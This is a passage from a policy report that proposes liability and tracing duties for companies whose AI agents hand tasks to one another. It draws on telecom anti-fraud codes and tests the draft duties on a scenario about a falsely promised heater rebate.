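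That argument is strongest when the flaw hurts the companies in charge. If attackers can steal data from MCP users, Anthropic and Google have good commercial reasons to fix it. The argument is much weaker for measures that protect outsiders. An identifier that follows a task from A to B to C would place some burden on all three companies and mainly benefit the man who received the threats, whom nobody on the governing board represents. The foundation could keep its small technical teams and still give some seats to consumer groups, fraud investigators and companies that only use agents. It could also publish its reasons whenever it rejects a security proposal. These changes would slow it down a little, but far less than a vote by national delegations would.

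Voluntary standards work well when companies benefit from adopting them, as they did with TCP/IP and MCP. Companies may not adopt a standard that requires them to give up revenue to protect other companies' customers, as happened with the unsigned code on global titles. Signing tasks, keeping records and answering traces mostly fall into this second category, so some compulsion will probably be necessary.

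But governments can also choose the wrong technology. European and American authorities required OSI in various settings and later let those requirements fade. The federal HTTPS rule worked better, partly because HTTPS had already been used and tested for years. Regulators of agents could require a result, such as a verifiable signature on every risky task, and let the technical bodies choose the format. As with HTTPS, testing should come first, so regulators should set a compliance date only after at least two independent companies have shown that their systems can work together using the format and someone has published free software for it. If the technical bodies have produced nothing usable after a year or two, the regulator would have good reason to choose a format itself.

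## A draft set of duties tested on one incident

A regulator that left the technical format to others would still have to write down who must do what, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. The table gives a one-page example, written for this report and not adopted by any regulator or industry body. The duties apply only to the risky tasks described earlier, such as spending money or contacting strangers.

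| Provider | Duty | Deadline | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originating | Identify the customer, and get evidence for any promise about money that strangers will receive | Before the task starts | It shares the victims' losses and cannot sign at level A for 30 days |
| Originating | Sign a statement of the approved action, promises and limits | With every task | Other companies must refuse the task |
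| Originating | Suspend a customer who appears to be committing fraud, and warn the companies downstream | One hour after it gets the evidence | It pays for losses after the deadline |
| Intermediate | Vet the companies it takes tasks from and sends them to | Before the first handoff | It pays the share of a neighbour that cannot pay |
| Intermediate | Forward the signed statement unchanged, and get the originating provider's signed approval for any new promise, target or action | Before the handoff | It shares the losses and cannot hand on risky tasks until its agent passes a test |
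| Terminating | Compare the task with the signed statement, and refuse anything beyond it | Before acting | It shares the losses |
| Terminating | Stop sending a message that three recipients report as false, and have a person review it | 15 minutes to stop, four hours to review | It pays for losses after the deadline and cannot send in bulk for 30 days |
| Terminating | Refund verified losses of up to $500 a person | Five business days after the claim | The register suspends it |
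| All three | Answer trace requests | One minute to name the neighbour, 24 hours for the full record | The register suspends it until it answers |
| All three | Keep handoff records | Two years | Investigators may assume that a missing record would have counted against it |

The terminating provider can recover the refunds it pays from the companies in breach, which share the cost equally up to $100,000 per incident. A court or arbitrator divides larger losses by fault. If no company is in breach, a shared fund pays.

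Some of these choices depart from telephone practice. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that a carrier give a neighbouring provider five business days' notice before cutting it off. An agent that sends 100 messages a minute would send at least 720,000 in that time, so under the draft a suspended company gets the reasons when it is suspended and can appeal afterwards. The draft borrows the FCC's idea of protecting companies from liability when they refuse a neighbour on objectively reasonable grounds. The FCC also proposed that carriers keep information about their neighbours for at least four years, but two years seems safer for handoff records, which can contain what people told their agents.

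### The carriers' codes of conduct

The closest existing model is the voluntary code against fraudulent calls that the Global Leaders' Forum wrote in 2018 with the i3forum, an association of international wholesale carriers. The code's seven principles cover management targets, detection, blocking, payments, information sharing, contract terms and revenue share numbers. By September 2025, 26 carriers had signed it.

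The carriers soon found that signing was not enough. Since 2021 the Global Leaders' Forum has published the names of those that pass an annual check. A carrier answers 26 multiple-choice questions, submits supporting documents, and has to score over 85% on each principle. In 2025 the forum added a peer review for its top grade. At least six other carriers have to review the applicant, and most of them have to give it 80% or more. The reviewers answer questions such as whether the applicant routinely rejects disputes without looking into them.

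Twenty-one carriers passed in 2025, but the check may be less strict than it sounds. Three of the 22 carriers surveyed (14%) scored between 71% and 80% on contract terms. At least two of these must have passed anyway, unless they corrected their answers afterwards. Commsrisk has also criticised the forum for attesting compliance without auditing it. The share of carriers that say a peer's result affects whether they trade with it fell from 68% in 2024 to 48% in 2025. One carrier warned that without consequences the process could become a "box-ticking exercise".

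The peer review is worth copying for agents, because C knows better than any auditor whether B answers its questions. The wording of GLF's *Code of Conduct for International Carriers on the prevention of fraudulent traffic* (2024) is too vague to copy. It commits carriers to "reasonable efforts" in following recommended processes, which is hard to enforce when something goes wrong. The main penalty for failing the check is being left off a list.

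In 2025 the i3forum published a second code, on knowing the customers who send calls and messages in bulk. Eric Priezkalns, who drafted it, argues in Commsrisk's *I Wrote a Global KYC Standard That Regulators Will Review* that tracing and signing achieve little without such checks. An investigator may trace a scam to its source and find a fake business that no rule required anyone to vet. Commsrisk's *Welcoming a New Global Know Your Customer Code of Conduct* adds that if only some companies vet their customers, criminals use the others. For each expectation in the code, a company must either comply or write its own rule and explain why it needed to, although some minimum expectations apply to everyone. This flexibility would suit the way A checks a shop's identity. It would not suit the deadlines, because C's explanation of why it kept sending does not help a victim.

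Commsrisk's *New SMS Dispute Process Will Combat Fraud, Says i3Forum* describes the i3forum's process for a carrier to refuse to pay for artificially generated texts. The carrier must give notice before the invoice or within 30 days of the traffic, and support the claim with message records and a police report or similar proof of an investigation. In the Global Leaders' Forum's 2025 survey, 59% of respondents would accept other evidence in place of a police report, because waiting for the police delays recovery. The draft also doesn't require a police report and relies on the handoff records instead.

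All these codes bind only the companies that sign them. Finland has partly solved this problem for text messages. Its communications regulator, Traficom, requires telecom operators to check customers and sender names, but lets them delegate the practical work by contract to companies further down the messaging chain, which must then follow the same code. A could bind B in this way, and B could bind C. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) is going further with two new conditions against scam texts, one of which is for businesses that are not telecom providers.

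### The Gradient Institute's controls

Carriers do not rewrite calls, so their codes do not address agents that change a task. Reid and colleagues do so for environments that several organisations share. They put some controls in an agreement that binds the organisations and the rest in the infrastructure through which their agents interact.

Several of the draft duties add numbers to these controls. The agreement would define important terms, set standards of conduct and name an arbitrator, so that a dispute does not stall when each side insists its agent acted correctly. It would also include a joint incident response plan. The infrastructure would tag each piece of text with its origin and keep the tag through every handoff. Before two agents commit to a deal, both would send a structured acknowledgement of its terms that people can check.

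Reid and colleagues also explain that voluntary restraint tends to fail because a company that limits its own agents loses business to competitors that do not. The shared framework therefore has to enforce the limits. They cite older research on common resources, which found that monitoring and graduated sanctions can work. This is why the draft mostly restricts the activity that went wrong before it suspends a company.

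Their report is an analysis rather than a rulebook, so it sets no deadlines and leaves participants to decide who is liable. It also excludes cases in which a person deliberately breaks the agreed rules, such as a fraudulent shop. Rules for agents have to cover such cases as well as agents that invent offers, which the carriers' codes don't cover.

### The heater campaign

Suppose a shop uses an assistant run by A. The assistant hands a sales campaign to a marketing agent at B, which hands delivery to a messaging agent at C. At 9 a.m. on Monday, C's agent starts texting 40,000 people who have agreed to receive marketing. It sends 100 messages a minute and finishes at 3.40 p.m. The message offers a heater for $400 and promises a $150 government rebate. Two hundred people buy the heater, which arrives and works, but the rebate does not exist. The buyers have lost $150 each, or $30,000 in all.

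This would be a small campaign by the standards of text fraud. BEREC (2025), the body of EU telecom regulators, published an example of over 210,000 phishing texts sent from one number in two days.

Together, the three companies earned $2,000 from the campaign, and the draft requires them to return it to the shared fund regardless of who was at fault. In all cases except where C ignores complaints, the first complaints come at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, when the first buyers try to claim the rebate. A trace then identifies B and A within two minutes, and the full records arrive by 10 a.m. on Thursday. C has until the following Wednesday to refund buyers who claim on Wednesday.

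### If the shop is a fraud

The shop made up the rebate, and its owner has emptied the shop's bank account. A had checked the owner's identity but accepted the rebate without the evidence that the draft required before the task started.

The records show the same promise in the shop's instruction, A's signed statement and everything B and C sent, so B and C met their duties. A has until 11 a.m. on Wednesday to suspend the shop and warn the others, and it cannot sign at level A for 30 days. C refunds the buyers and recovers the $30,000 from A, which can use the identity documents it collected to pursue the owner. If the shop had shown A a convincing forged letter about the rebate, A would have met its duty and the fund would pay.

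Under present law alone, the buyers have a good claim against the shop, but the shop has no money. A claim against A would be difficult, since courts in many countries rarely award damages for purely financial losses that one stranger carelessly causes another. Few lawyers would take a case worth $150, or even $30,000 for the whole group. Some buyers might get their card company to reverse the payment, but the rest would probably get nothing.

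To get the better result, A also has to check promises about money in honest shops' campaigns. This adds real work, although A could automate much of it, and the duty does not cover ordinary sales talk about how warm the heater is.

### If B's agent invented the offer

The shop is honest and asked only for an advertisement for a $400 heater. B's agent read about a rebate for a different model and added the rebate to the message.

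A's request does not mention the rebate, which first appears in B's. B needed A's signed approval before handing the message to C. C should have refused to send it, because its copy of A's signed statement did not mention a rebate. B and C are both in breach, so each pays $15,000. B's agent cannot hand on risky tasks until it passes a test, such as handling a set of invented campaigns without adding any promises. C's other services continue, and A and the shop face no penalty.

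An equal split is arguably generous to B, which caused the error. But it gives C a strong reason to make the comparison, and working out fairer shares would use up much of the money. It also means an invented offer reaches the public only when two companies fail.

The buyers could also get their money under present law, but from a different company. Since the UK's competition regulator treats a business's AI agent much like an employee, the buyers would claim against the shop, which did nothing wrong. The shop could try to recover the money from A, whose contract may limit its liability to the fee it charged. B might never pay, even though it wrote the false promise and is not a mere conduit.

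### If C ignored complaints

This time the rebate was an honest mistake. Some recipients look it up on Monday morning and tell C that it does not exist. The third complaint arrives at 9.45 a.m., so C has to stop by 10 a.m. It has sent 6,000 messages by then, but its agent files the complaints as ordinary replies and sends the other 34,000.

If buyers were spread evenly across the messages, 30 of them came from the first 6,000 and lost $4,500, which the fund pays. The other 170 lost $25,500, which C pays. C also loses its right to send in bulk for 30 days, which is hard on its other customers, who need to find another company in the meantime.

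Applying the duties to this incident depends on when the complaints arrived. C holds those records, so its system should send each person who complains an automatic receipt showing the time. Because the threshold is low, a rival shop could stop a campaign with three false complaints. C can limit this by counting only complaints from numbers it has texted, and its reviewer can restart an honest campaign within four hours. But a four-hour pause could still ruin a one-day sale, so the threshold may need to rise with the size of the campaign.

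C is in a weak position under current law too, because it had notice and did nothing. The Federal Trade Commission bans helping a telemarketer while consciously avoiding knowledge of its lies. That ban would apply to C if the mistake had been a fraud and if the rule covers these texts. But a private person can sue under the rule only over a loss of more than $50,000, so the buyers would need a regulator to take up a $30,000 case.

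### If everyone acted reasonably

The shop copied the rebate from a government web page that still listed it on Monday morning, although the money had run out on Friday. As evidence, A saved a dated copy of the page. B repeated the promise word for word, and C checked it against A's statement. The records show this, so nobody is cut off. C refunds the buyers and the fund reimburses C. After the returned fees, the net cost to the fund is $28,000.

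The buyers may not need the fund. Under many consumer laws, a seller is liable for a misleading claim even if it made the claim in good faith, so the shop might owe the $30,000 anyway. If so, the fund should be able to recover the money from the shop. Otherwise, a levy on everyone's tasks would pay for promises that brought one shop 200 sales. The draft's main advantage for the buyers is that they get their money in a week without having to work out whom to sue.

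The draft also has a gap, because in this version every company met its duties and 40,000 people still received a false promise. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, which give people time to step in before a transaction becomes final. C could similarly text 1,000 people and wait two days before texting the rest. About five would buy the heater, and their complaints on Wednesday would stop the campaign at a loss of $750. But the wait would be a nuisance for most shops, so it makes sense only for new customers and for promises that someone else will pay.

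### Measures of success

The best measure of such rules is how much people lose per million risky tasks. But many victims never report a loss, and those who do may take months. Five other measures give an earlier warning.

| Measure | How to count it | A bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of handoffs signed | Signed risky handoffs as a share of all risky handoffs, with small companies counted separately | 95% overall, but most complaints concern the unsigned 5% |
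| Accuracy of attestations | Share of randomly chosen level A tasks for which the signer can produce its evidence | Below 99%, or as many complaints about level A tasks as about level C tasks |
| Traces completed | Share of all trace requests that reach an identified customer within 24 hours | Many traces end at the same few companies, which say they cannot find the record |
| Time to disconnect | Time from the first good evidence against a company to the last risky task that anyone accepts from it | Several days, when a whole campaign takes less than seven hours |
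| Wrongful blocks | Share of randomly chosen blocks that an independent reviewer finds unjustified | More than a few per cent, or a reported rate of zero because nobody can appeal |

The thresholds are guesses that a regulator should revise after a year of data. The choice of what to count matters more. Small companies need their own figure for signing because, among American telephone companies, the smaller carriers lag far behind the largest ones. An average would hide that gap, and fraudsters are likely to route their traffic through the smaller companies.

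Auditors need a large enough sample to check accuracy. If 1% of a company's level A attestations are false, a random sample of 100 will contain no false ones about 37% of the time. With a sample of 300, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%. A small company may not sign 300 such tasks in a month, so an auditor could combine several months. An auditor should also be suspicious of a test that almost everyone passes, as 21 of 22 carriers did in the check on the voluntary code.

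Investigators can inflate the completion rate for traces by opening only the cases they expect to solve. They can then report 95% while most victims never get a trace. The figure should therefore include the requests they turned down, with the reasons. A trace that ends at a stolen identity should also count as incomplete, even if every company answered on time.

Time to disconnect and wrongful blocks have to appear side by side, because a company can improve either one by making the other worse. C could cut off every neighbour at the first complaint and report an excellent disconnection time. Appeals alone would undercount the wrongful blocks. If reviewers reverse 40 of 1,000 blocks on appeal, the wrongful-block rate looks like 4%, but if only one in ten wrongly blocked companies appeals, the true rate is 40%. Small companies are the least likely to appeal, so the reviewer should check a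 random sample of blocks.
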